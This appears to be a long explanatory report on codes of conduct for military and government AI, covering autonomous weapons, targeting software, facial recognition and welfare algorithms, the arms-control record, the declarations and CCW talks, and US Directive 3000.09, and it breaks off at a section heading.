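# Codes of conduct for military and government AI use, and how they could be enforced

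## What a code of conduct is, and what it takes to enforce one

A code of conduct for artificial intelligence (AI) is a written set of rules on how people and institutions may use it. Codes address states, government agencies, companies or members of a profession, and most are not legally binding. Codes for governments' own use of AI cover soldiers who use it to choose targets, officers who use it to identify people, and ministries that let it decide who receives public money. Codes tend to describe at length what users should do, with very little on who will check compliance or what happens to users who break the rules.

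Arms control has dealt with the same gap for much longer. States have agreed to limits on weapons since the nineteenth century, some with inspectors and many without, and a number of those limits have held even in wartime. Whether rules on AI could hold as well depends first on how governments use AI, because a face-recognition app and a drone that finds its own target leave different traces and fall under different authorities.

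### Four kinds of state use

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. On 6 July 2026, about six small drones flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, says the drones had cameras but no antennas through which an operator could have reached them. Software on board one drone selected its target, most likely propane tanks of a kind it had learned to recognise. The drone missed and hit an apartment building, killing three people. This account comes largely from the Ukrainian side, but recovered hardware supports it. Investigators found an Nvidia minicomputer, a model that retails from $249, inside two of the drones, and the attack code was unencrypted.

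Both armies had already been flying drones with machine vision for two years. Usually an operator picks the target, and the software only holds the lock for the final seconds, after jamming has cut the radio link. Soldiers call this last-mile autonomy, but it falls outside the definition because a person chose the target. The definition also doesn't depend on whether a weapon uses AI. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) points out that using AI only to navigate does not make a weapon autonomous, and News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) notes that some autonomous weapons contain no AI.

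A decision-support system sorts data or proposes targets, while a person formally decides. The US armed forces use one, Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data inputs for commanders. On 28 February 2026, in the opening attack on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reconstructs the error from the accounts of unnamed officials who took part in an investigation that the Department of Defense has not published. Maven listed the site under an outdated label, as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Staff used the software to do target-list work in minutes instead of hours, and some expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and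 that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

The Minab site still went through the usual multi-stage review, so having a human "in the loop" was no guarantee. In *Modernizing Arms Control*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Persi Paoli, Vignard and colleagues (2020) had already described the danger of automation bias, where people rely on a machine's output without questioning it. They also warned of the reverse, where people reject an output merely because an algorithm produced it.

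Surveillance is the third use. Agents of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) use a phone app called Mobile Fortify. An agent photographs a face, and software from the company NEC converts the picture into a numerical template. The system then compares the template with millions of government records, including passport and visa photographs, and returns possible matches with names and dates of birth, according to Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The Independent's *ICE is using Border Patrol mobile facial recognition technology* reports that, according to officials, the app has been used over 100,000 times. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees ICE, says the app is lawful, while privacy advocates call it unchecked overreach. DHS's *AI Use Case Inventory* for 2025 lists it as "deployed" and "high-impact".

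The fourth use is making administrative decisions. Since November 2025, Australia has required an algorithmic tool for classifying older people who apply for care at home. A human assessor interviews the applicant and enters the answers, then two algorithms set the funding level and the place in the queue. The assessor may not change the result, even when it looks clinically wrong. Social Mag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) mentions that the system gave a woman with a progressive neurological disease a wait of ten to eleven months. One family's complaint cannot establish the overall error rate, and the official inquiry that recorded it did not test the algorithm's clinical accuracy. Britain's welfare department is testing a machine-learning model for a narrower job. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the model selects benefit claims for review, and staff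 decide what to do about them.

### From professional code to treaty

Rules on these uses come in several legal forms.

| Instrument | Who must follow it | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|
| Professional code | Members of the profession | Membership of the body that issued it |
| Conditions of use | A customer who accepts the supplier's terms | The contract |
| Political declaration | No one in law; endorsing states announce what they intend | Reputation and other states' expectations |
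| National directive | Officials and soldiers under the authority that issued it | The chain of command |
| Treaty or protocol | States that ratify it | International law |

Other tools include technical standards, export controls and confidence-building measures (voluntary exchanges of information or contact meant to reduce suspicion). Persi Paoli and colleagues judged that the softer tools had better short-term prospects, because so many private actors build AI and relations between the great powers are poor. They conceded that such tools can be hard to verify and enforce.

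Rules with more legal force do not always have more effect in practice. A US officer who ignores Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons, has disobeyed an order from his superiors. A treaty affects that officer only through such orders. But the authority that issues a directive can rewrite it, and a directive does not bind other countries. That is one reason many governments want a binding instrument on autonomous weapons. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 members, gave themselves two years to draft an instrument. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), they left open whether it will be legally binding.

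The law of war applies to military AI even without a code of conduct. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require an attacker to do what is feasible to spare civilians, which includes checking that the target is what the attacker thinks it is. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires its parties to review the legality of a new weapon before they use it, and Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states could agree to put decision-support software through the same review. Domestic law has to protect the person whom an immigration agent scans in peacetime and the Australian pensioner, because these rules don't cover them.

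### Compliance, verification and enforcement

Debates about "enforceable" rules often confuse compliance, verification and enforcement. Compliance is conduct that matches the rule for any reason, even if the forbidden act was never worth doing. Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies. Enforcement is what someone does to prevent, correct or punish a breach. A state can comply for decades without inspections, and inspectors can prove a breach that nobody then acts on.

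Five questions bring out which of these a given code provides for:

1. Who is bound?
2. To what act?
3. Who looks?
4. Who judges?
5. What follows?

The Minab strike shows that enforcement can stall at the fifth question, what follows a breach, even when the rule is binding, the required act is clear and an outside body has found a breach. The rule on precautions requires the United States to do everything feasible to verify a target. Before the strike, nobody outside the ordinary targeting process had to check the target. Review by civilian-harm specialists had become routine but was never mandatory, and cuts had reduced the team at US Central Command from ten people to one. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that no specialist reviewed the site. Afterwards, the Department of Defense investigated itself, and a UN fact-finding mission carried out an outside investigation. The mission found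 that the US had failed in its duty to take precautions and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. By late September 2026, the US had not publicly accepted responsibility. The most concrete correction on record came from the supplier, Palantir, which reportedly added a function to Maven that re-checks the intelligence behind a target.

### How much oversight arms control has had

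Most codes on AI leave the third question blank, and so do many arms-control agreements. Wan, Tefera and colleagues, in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021, taken from a database at Uppsala University, into four levels of oversight:

- *Verified compliance*: an independent body has rights of access and can confirm what states report.
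- *Demonstrated compliance*: states report on themselves and nobody confirms it.
- *Consultation*: parties can raise concerns, with no binding mechanism behind them.
- *None.*

The last group is the largest, at nearly 40 per cent. Most agreements with independent verification date from the 1990s, when states concluded 17. They concluded none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues conclude that inspection needs a rare political moment, when rivals feel highly vulnerable to each other but still trust each other enough to let inspectors in.

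These numbers are useful for scale but provisional. They came from a two-day research sprint in April 2026 and appeared as a blog report. One of the report's headings misstates the 40 per cent of agreements as 40 per cent of "regulated weapons". A drop to zero may partly reflect states signing fewer agreements of any kind. The larger problem is that counting agreements with oversight does not show whether the oversight made states keep them.

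Nor does the absence of inspectors mean that nobody can see. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists several agreements with no formal verification regime, among them the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no verification clause either, perhaps because a battleship under construction is hard to hide. For the nuclear limits of the SALT talks in the 1970s, the two superpowers relied on their own satellites. (Wan and colleagues count SALT among the triumphs of independent inspection, so their top category may be broader than its description.)

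### When limits on weapons have held

If formal oversight doesn't decide whether limits last, other factors must. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, by Lamberth and Scharre, identifies two, which are whether states want a limit and whether it can work. In deciding whether they want one, states weigh the weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, meaning cruel injuries, indiscriminate effects or a threat to stability. Military value usually matters more. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical weapons, yet chemical weapons are the ones most states have given up. Whether a limit can work depends on how clear the line is, whether armed forces can stay behind it, whether rivals can verify that they do, and how few states need to agree.

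The ban on blinding lasers is the standard example of success, and an encouraging one, although it was an easy case. A 1995 protocol to the CCW bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. It defines them by the purpose of their design rather than by a maximum power, which engineers would soon have overtaken. Armies gave up little, because they may still use "dazzlers", which blind soldiers for a moment and put them out of action just as well. The CCW has no inspectors, so the ban probably worked more because it drew a clear line and demanded little of armies than because anyone could detect violations.

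Restraint on bombing cities, by contrast, did not last. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited the bombardment of "undefended" cities, a distinction that made little sense once it became clear how poorly any city could defend itself from the air. Britain and Germany still began the Second World War by bombing only military targets, because each feared retaliation. In August 1940, German crews flew off course and hit central London by mistake. Britain bombed Berlin in response, and Hitler answered with the Blitz. Aircraft were too valuable to give up, and because the rule banned only some bombing, one navigation error was enough to break it.

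Lamberth and Scharre conclude from such cases that an agreement's legal status seems to make little difference to whether states comply, which matters for codes of conduct. States broke a binding ban on poison gas in the First World War, while the Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal arrangement to limit missile exports, has had some success. States comply mostly because of reciprocity, the expectation that a rival will answer a breach in kind. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow's study of 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991, in which a violation by one side almost always led to violations by the other. Written agreements still help, because they make it clear to both sides what counts as a violation.

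One weakness of this account is that it works best in hindsight. An analyst can easily call a weapon low-value because armies gave it up, then explain that they gave it up because its value was low. The CNAS study partly answers this objection with chemical weapons, which most states renounced even though they have battlefield uses (the mere threat of gas forces an enemy to fight in masks). The conditions are still the best available guide to which limits are unlikely to succeed.

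Autonomous weapons do badly on most of them. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year, so the military value of machine vision is no longer speculative. It is also hard to draw a line between last-mile autonomy and full autonomy, since the only difference can be whether somebody designated a target before the software took over. Software is hard to observe too, because a "smart" weapon can look exactly like a "dumb" one. Lamberth and Scharre add that a state could load new code as soon as inspectors had left. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia could read the targeting code because they had the wreckage and the module was not encrypted, but other manufacturers may encrypt theirs in future.

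Reciprocity cannot enforce a code on civilian uses, because a pensioner with a bad score cannot retaliate against a ministry. Pressure has to come from institutions at home, as some has in Australia. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees the federal administration, reported on 26 October 2026 that the health ministry had managed the home-care system unreasonably, and recommended changing the law so that assessors can overrule the software. Months earlier, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, the ministry had received 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate had passed a bill to make the same change, which still needed the lower house's approval.

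## International declarations on military AI: what they say and who has joined

Governments that want to influence how other countries' forces use AI have mostly written political declarations, which create no legal duty. Since 2023 they have produced one declaration led by the United States, three at international summits, and a series of UN resolutions. Talks on a treaty have gone on in Geneva for more than a decade.

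### How a pledge can matter without legal force

A declaration can change conduct in several ways. It gives states a shared standard, so a foreign minister can point out departures from it. It gives officials at home a reason to write orders that match it. A state that breaks a public promise also loses reputation, at least if others find out. And a treaty can later adopt wording that governments have grown used to. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, for example, took most of its principles from a declaration the UN General Assembly adopted in 1963.

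The closest comparison for a pledge about a military technology also comes from space. On 15 November 2021, Russia destroyed one of its own defunct satellites with a missile. The impact left more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris, and the crew of the International Space Station had to shelter in their spacecraft. On 18 April 2022, the United States pledged not to conduct destructive tests of this kind. That December, the General Assembly called on all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. By the end of 2023, 37 states had made the pledge, including every member of the European Union.

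Breaking this pledge in secret is almost impossible, because radar picks up the debris and satellite operators have to steer around it for years. No state is known to have carried out such a test in the three years after the American announcement. This is only limited evidence that the pledge works, because only four states have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile, and three of them (Russia, China and India) have not joined. Such tests were also rare before the pledge, with eleven years between the American one in 2008 and the Indian one in 2019. The United States gave up little by making the pledge, since it had already shown that it could hit a satellite, and the pledge still allows it to own the missiles and test them against an empty point in space.

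Still, the pledge names an act that outsiders can see. The declarations on military AI mostly describe procedures inside a defence ministry.

### The American declaration and the summit documents

The US State Department presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and issued a revised version with ten measures that November. Under it, endorsing states should review the legality of their military AI, have senior officials oversee high-consequence applications, define what each system is for, and test it throughout its life. They should train personnel to understand a system's limits and resist automation bias, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Much of this resembles what the US had already ordered its own forces to do in Directive 3000.09.

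Nearly 60 states had endorsed the declaration by the end of 2024, but Russia and China had not. The endorsing states pledged to release "appropriate information" on how they carry it out, and each state decides for itself what is appropriate. Such self-reporting is at most "demonstrated compliance" on the scale that Wan and colleagues used for arms-control agreements. The revised version of the declaration dropped a sentence from the first version on keeping humans in control of actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons.

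The declaration's current standing is doubtful. Under the Trump administration, the US, which sponsored it, has voted against a UN resolution on military AI and declined to endorse the latest summit document. Neither act withdraws the declaration, but opposing these milder texts makes it harder for the US to criticize other countries for ignoring the declaration.

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Manoj Harjani and Mei Ching Liu compare the summits' three outcome documents in *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore.

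| Summit | Document | States endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 40 by late February 2026 | No | No |

Eighty-five states attended the A Coruña summit, and 35 endorsed the document there. Five more had joined by late February. RSIS blames the low number of endorsements on lost momentum after a long delay, poor relations between China and the US, and a new rift between the US and Europe over Greenland, among other things. Harjani and Liu reject the idea that a parallel UN process drew states away, because the Netherlands and South Korea also sponsored the UN resolutions. This doesn't fully rule it out, since a small foreign ministry may still prefer to follow one process instead of two.

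Pathways to Action is weaker than the Seoul document, yet fewer states endorsed it. A Global Commission set up through the REAIM process had made five core recommendations in 2025. Pathways to Action takes up two of them, which are to base military AI on law and ethical principles and to adopt national policies that keep humans responsible. It leaves out the other three, which are a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts. The Seoul document had at least mentioned human control over nuclear decisions.

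The Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue's *Code of conduct on artificial intelligence in military systems* is a draft from outside government. It came out of two years of consultations among Chinese, American and other experts, including academics and former officials with military, intelligence and weapons-design backgrounds. The organisers wanted to see whether discreet talks, away from public positions, could find common limits before military AI systems became too widespread to restrict. The draft doesn't bind any government, but if governments wanted an agreement, their officials could use its wording, which Chinese and American specialists have already argued over.

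### Which words an outsider could test

Between 2024 and 2026, a group of governmental experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) drafted the "elements" of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. The group's *Rolling Text*, as it stood in December 2025, has a clause on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to ThePrint, the clause is meant to ensure that systems which find and attack targets without human intervention comply with the law of war. The phrase combines two competing formulas, "appropriate levels of human judgment" from US policy and "meaningful human control", which treaty advocates want.

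Suppose an investigator reaches the site of a strike and has the wreckage, but none of the attacker's records.

| Word | What the investigator could establish |
|---|---|
| "context-appropriate" | Nothing. The state that used the weapon decides what the context required. |
| "human" | Whether the weapon had a radio link through which a person could have acted, but not whether anyone did. |
| "judgement" | Nothing directly. Logs might show how long an operator looked at a target and what was on the screen, but the attacker holds them. |
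| "control" | Whether recovered software had an abort function or limits on time and area, but not whether those limits were sensible. |

The drones at Zaporizhzhia had no antennas, so no one could intervene once they were in flight. But an officer may have chosen the area and the type of target before launch, and a state could still describe that choice as human judgment appropriate to the context.

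Earlier drafts restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This excluded objects such as a civilian bus, which can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers but may be carrying civilians again by the time a weapon finds it. The restriction was also easier to check, because an investigator can tell a tank from a bus. By August 2026 it was no longer in the draft. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, objected to the deletion in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

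According to RBC-Ukraine's *Россия не сняла возражений*, the American and Russian delegations then spent about 15 hours amending the draft in Geneva and cut more from it, including a requirement that a person check targets preselected by AI before a strike. That rule required a specific act, though proving a breach would still have required the attacker's logs. Austria later complained that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, according to the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting.

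The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, with the phrase reordered to "control and human judgment". According to a UN transcript of that day's session, Turkey's delegate said that the references to control and human judgment set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of a weapon. Several states could therefore accept the same words while expecting different conduct.

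The definition of the weapons is more precise. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that it depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The ban on blinding lasers instead depends on what a weapon was designed to do. Capability is the better test for an inspector, because engineers can examine a captured weapon but not its designers' intentions. In den Bosch also said that if soldiers pick out a particular enemy formation themselves, it counts as a specific group of targets, but if they give the software a category and it selects which objects to attack, the system falls within the definition. On this reading, the definition covers a drone that looks for anything resembling a propane tank, but probably not one that only stays locked on an operator's chosen target for the last few seconds.

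### The votes at the General Assembly

General Assembly resolutions on these subjects don't bind states either, but a recorded vote makes each government take a position. In December 2024 the United States voted for the Assembly's first resolution on AI in the military domain, which only Russia and North Korea opposed. A year later the Assembly adopted a new version by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. The UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States among the five opponents, with Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi. The resolution's main practical step was to convene informal exchanges of views in Geneva, so a burden on US forces is unlikely to explain the American reversal. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, reported the same opposition at the committee stage.

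UN resolutions on autonomous weapons have kept broad support while becoming more demanding. In 2024, 166 states voted for the General Assembly's resolution, according to the UN. In 2025, the vote in the First Committee, which handles disarmament before the full Assembly votes, was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots. In that resolution, the General Assembly asked the CCW parties to finish their draft elements "with a view to future negotiations". The 2026 resolution, which called for states to negotiate an instrument, passed in committee on 29 October by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it, and China abstained.

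States divide differently over nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government published its own account of the meeting, but they signed no agreement and set up no way to check each other's compliance. Satellites cannot show whether a person or a machine makes a launch decision. The statement still gave officials in both countries their own leader's position to cite against proposals to automate that decision.

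In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution calling for "human control and oversight" of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, and RSIS notes that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained.

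This doesn't prove that those states intend to automate a launch. Command, control and communications also includes far more than the final decision, such as the networks that carry warnings and orders. A government could sincerely want a person to decide on a launch and still refuse outside demands about every system that supports the decision. But if software filters the warning data and suggests a response, a president with ten minutes to decide may rely on it as the staff at Minab relied on Maven's outdated label. A promise limited to the launch decision was easier to make, but it doesn't cover that risk.

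### What the Geneva conference decided

The CCW parties considered the experts' report at their Seventh Review Conference, which opened on 16 November 2026. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to an Associated Press report carried by WFTV. RBC-Ukraine reported that they wanted a treaty within a year. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028.

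The verb was a compromise. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, said some delegations had objected to "negotiate". The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form, according to A News. Two more years of drafting may therefore end in another political declaration.

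Russia was the most determined opponent. In September its delegation had said that existing law fully applies to these weapons, that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. At the conference it demanded limits on participation by the European Union and non-governmental organisations, which delayed the start, according to The Insider's *Россия, США и другие военные державы заблокировали разработку обязательного договора ООН*. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that several formal meetings were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections. Unnamed diplomats told the Guardian that Russia was deliberately stalling, while the Americans were looking for a text everyone could accept.

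The United States did not want a binding commitment either. In early October it had proposed a five-year process towards a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior. China's position is more ambiguous. It says it favours a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. India wanted more time for deliberation and warned against stigmatising new technology.

Accounts conflict on where the countries in between stood. Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as preferring a non-binding agreement. The same article counts European and NATO states among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one. France had told the September meeting that the next mandate could be to negotiate, but that France would work towards whatever had consensus. Perhaps several of these governments would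 have accepted a binding protocol but were unwilling to push for one. Turkey's position is clearer, since it had said in September that the experts' work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

The size of the majority also depends on the question. In committee, 163 states voted to negotiate "an instrument", which leaves the legal form open. At the conference, more than 95 states spoke in favour of a treaty, which would be binding, according to Stop Killer Robots, cited by A News.

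### Is existing law enough?

States that oppose a treaty argue that the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions already apply to every weapon, including autonomous ones, and that armed forces mainly need guidance on how to apply them. Guidance is easier to revise than a treaty as technology changes. Russia adds that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, so restricting them might lead to more deaths. In September the United States proposed that states explain in more detail how the existing rules apply and voluntarily exchange information on their practice. Such exchanges would be a confidence-building measure even if states never agreed on an instrument.

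One reply is that general rules leave each state to interpret them for itself. Austria warned of a "myriad of national approaches". Turkey, for example, is not a party to Additional Protocol I and insisted that it would carry out legal reviews of weapons only according to its own obligations. The United States is not a party either, though it reviews its weapons as a matter of its own policy. So the treaty duty to review new weapons, one of the main safeguards in existing law, does not bind two of the states that consider existing law sufficient.

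The other reply is that existing law permits some weapons that should be banned. The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, because it thinks they would create a significant risk of violations in almost any realistic combat. A machine would have to recognise a soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender. Existing law forbids attacking that soldier but does not forbid the type of weapon. The ICRC also warns that police forces or criminals could acquire such weapons. If governments think some autonomous weapons should be banned however carefully they are used, guidance on the present rules can't achieve that. Much of the argument about legal form is a disagreement about whether any autonomous weapons should be banned outright.

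Advocates of binding rules also say time is short. Human Rights Watch (2026), in a joint statement with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year negotiating mandate before these weapons become entrenched in military practice. Their concern fits Lamberth and Scharre's finding on military value, that armies rarely give up weapons they have come to depend on.

Lamberth and Scharre concluded that an agreement's legal status seems to make little difference to compliance, which weakens the advocates' case for a legally binding agreement. Binding law already applied to the Minab strike. A protocol requiring "control and human judgment", a phrase every party interprets differently, would probably change less than a political pledge never to field a weapon whose target profile is a person. Ratification can still make a clear rule more durable, because it usually requires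 a parliamentary debate and domestic legislation, which make it harder for the next government to drop the commitment quietly. By contrast, the United States reversed its position on military AI at the UN with a single vote.

### Negotiating without the opponents

Any single party to the CCW can block a decision. According to Antena 3, this is why the convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years. That is nearly right, but it omits a 2003 protocol on clearing unexploded munitions after a war.

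There are ways around the veto. Panama suggested exploring Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of parties have a conference called to consider a new protocol, though the consensus rule could still block the result. A News mentions the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 66 of them CCW parties. Not all supporters of a treaty want to move the talks out of the CCW. South Africa wanted a negotiating mandate but warned that splitting the talks among several forums could deepen divisions.

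States have negotiated a weapons treaty outside the CCW before. In November 2006, the CCW parties failed to agree to negotiate on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area and leave many unexploded for civilians to find. Norway invited willing governments to Oslo the following February. Fifteen months later, in May 2008, more than 100 states adopted a treaty that bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. RBC-Ukraine quotes Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch arguing against the American five-year plan on the grounds that states can agree on a treaty in 15 months.

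The standard objection to such a treaty is that only states with nothing to give up will join. In News' *No clear mandate for negotiations on outlawing killer robots* (2021), diplomats warned that a ban would be of little use if dozens of countries joined that made no autonomous weapons. The cluster munitions treaty is a partial counterexample, because some of its about 110 parties had stockpiles. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, nearly 1.5 million munitions, and no party is known to have used the weapon since joining. The stigma also had an effect in the United States, which is not a party. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016, partly because of the political climate.

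The cluster munitions treaty has restrained its members, but the war in Ukraine showed that it has done little to stop armies outside it that think they need the weapon. Russia and Ukraine, which are not parties, have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending them to Ukraine in July 2023. Lithuania withdrew from the treaty in March 2025, citing the threat from Russia. The same 2021 article described cluster munitions as practically outlawed worldwide, which was an overstatement even then.

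Leaving can also make a later compromise harder. In 2011 the United States backed a CCW protocol that would have banned older cluster munitions and allowed newer ones. Many states that had joined the stricter treaty opposed it, and it failed. The protocol might have removed large American and Russian stocks, but it would also have given legal cover to the weapons that remained.

A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to carry out. Officials can count and destroy cluster munitions, and investigators can identify unexploded ones on the battlefield, but a software update can make an ordinary drone autonomous. The ICRC's proposed ban on weapons that target people is therefore probably the most promising subject for such a treaty, because investigators who recover an unencrypted module can read what the software was set to detect, as they did at Zaporizhzhia. A breach of a general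 duty of human control would still be hard to prove without the attacker's own records.

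## How armed forces turn principles into orders

Soldiers usually work from orders, manuals and drills that other people have derived from ethical principles, and any of those people can narrow a principle, omit it or add an exception. The United States publishes an unusual number of these documents, so it is the best place to trace one principle, that people should exercise judgment over the use of force, from the Secretary of Defense down to the operator of a weapon.

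| Step | Who signs | Document | How the principle can be waived or lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical principle | Secretary of Defense | List of five principles (2020) | A project ignores it and nothing follows |
| Directive | Deputy Secretary of Defense | Directive 3000.09 (2012, revised 2023) | Exempt categories, an urgent-need waiver, or a rewrite |
| Weapons review | Lawyers of the service buying the weapon | Legal opinion, usually unpublished | The software changes after the opinion |
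| Testing | Test officials | Test report | Short tests, or conditions easier than combat |
| Doctrine | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Manual on targeting | A commander departs from it |
| Rules of engagement | Secretary of Defense, then commanders | Orders for an operation, mostly classified | A broad rule clears a whole category of targets |
| Training | The services and unit commanders | Courses and drills | Operators learn to trust the machine |
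| Record | The unit and its headquarters | Logs and incident reports | Nobody keeps them, or no outsider sees them |

### From the principle to the directive

In February 2020, US Secretary of Defense Mark Esper adopted five ethical principles, which require the Defense Department's use of AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Responsible" means that personnel exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and remain answerable for what the AI does. "Governable" means, among other things, that they can switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles apply to all of the department's AI, in and out of combat, but Esper attached no approval process or penalty to them.

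For weapons, the approval process comes from Directive 3000.09, which the Department first issued in November 2012, before the principles. Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks signed the current version in January 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Under this version, commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be able to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force.

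The phrase requires less than it seems to. *The NDAA*, a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026), cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads it as not requiring manual control of a weapon, which may operate on its own once a person has assessed the surroundings and decided to deploy it. On her reading, an officer who checks that a valley contains only enemy vehicles, then launches a weapon that picks among them, has exercised judgment. Michael Horowitz, whose office handled the 2023 revision, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The directive is a procedure for getting weapons approved, and whether it restrains anyone depends on who has to go through it.

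### Who approves a weapon, and who can skip approval

An autonomous weapon normally needs senior approval twice. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it before formal development. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, and the Vice Chairman must approve it before forces use it in operations. Among other things, these officials look for evidence that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will stop or ask an operator for input if it can't.

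Several categories are exempt from this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend a base, ship or vehicle against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle one by one, as long as the targets are objects;
- since 2023, supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels in the same way;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects.

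The exemption for air defence is reasonable because a ship's crew cannot approve every shot against a dozen incoming missiles. But it covers the kind of weapon involved in some of the best-known accidents. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen, even though crews were supervising the batteries, as the exemption requires. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Department, later found that the batteries worked largely automatically and that their crews had learned in training to trust the software.

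A decision-support system such as Maven doesn't go through senior review either, because it doesn't fire weapons. The directive would not have changed how staff chose the school in Minab as a target.

The Deputy Secretary can waive a required review in cases of "urgent military need". Until recently he could do so without telling anyone outside the Department. Under the defence act for fiscal 2026, the Department must notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of a waiver. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, though the Department may add a classified annex. Earlier acts require an annual report on approvals and deployments until 2029, and a briefing within 30 days of any change to the directive. Congress therefore learns of exceptions only after they are made. If a new directive exempted more weapons from review, the Department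 would also have fewer waivers to report.

People inside the system also disagree about which weapons the directive covers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that the definitions need an update because people do not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons matters most, since a programme manager who can describe a drone as semi-autonomous avoids two rounds of approval.

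### Weapons reviews and software that changes

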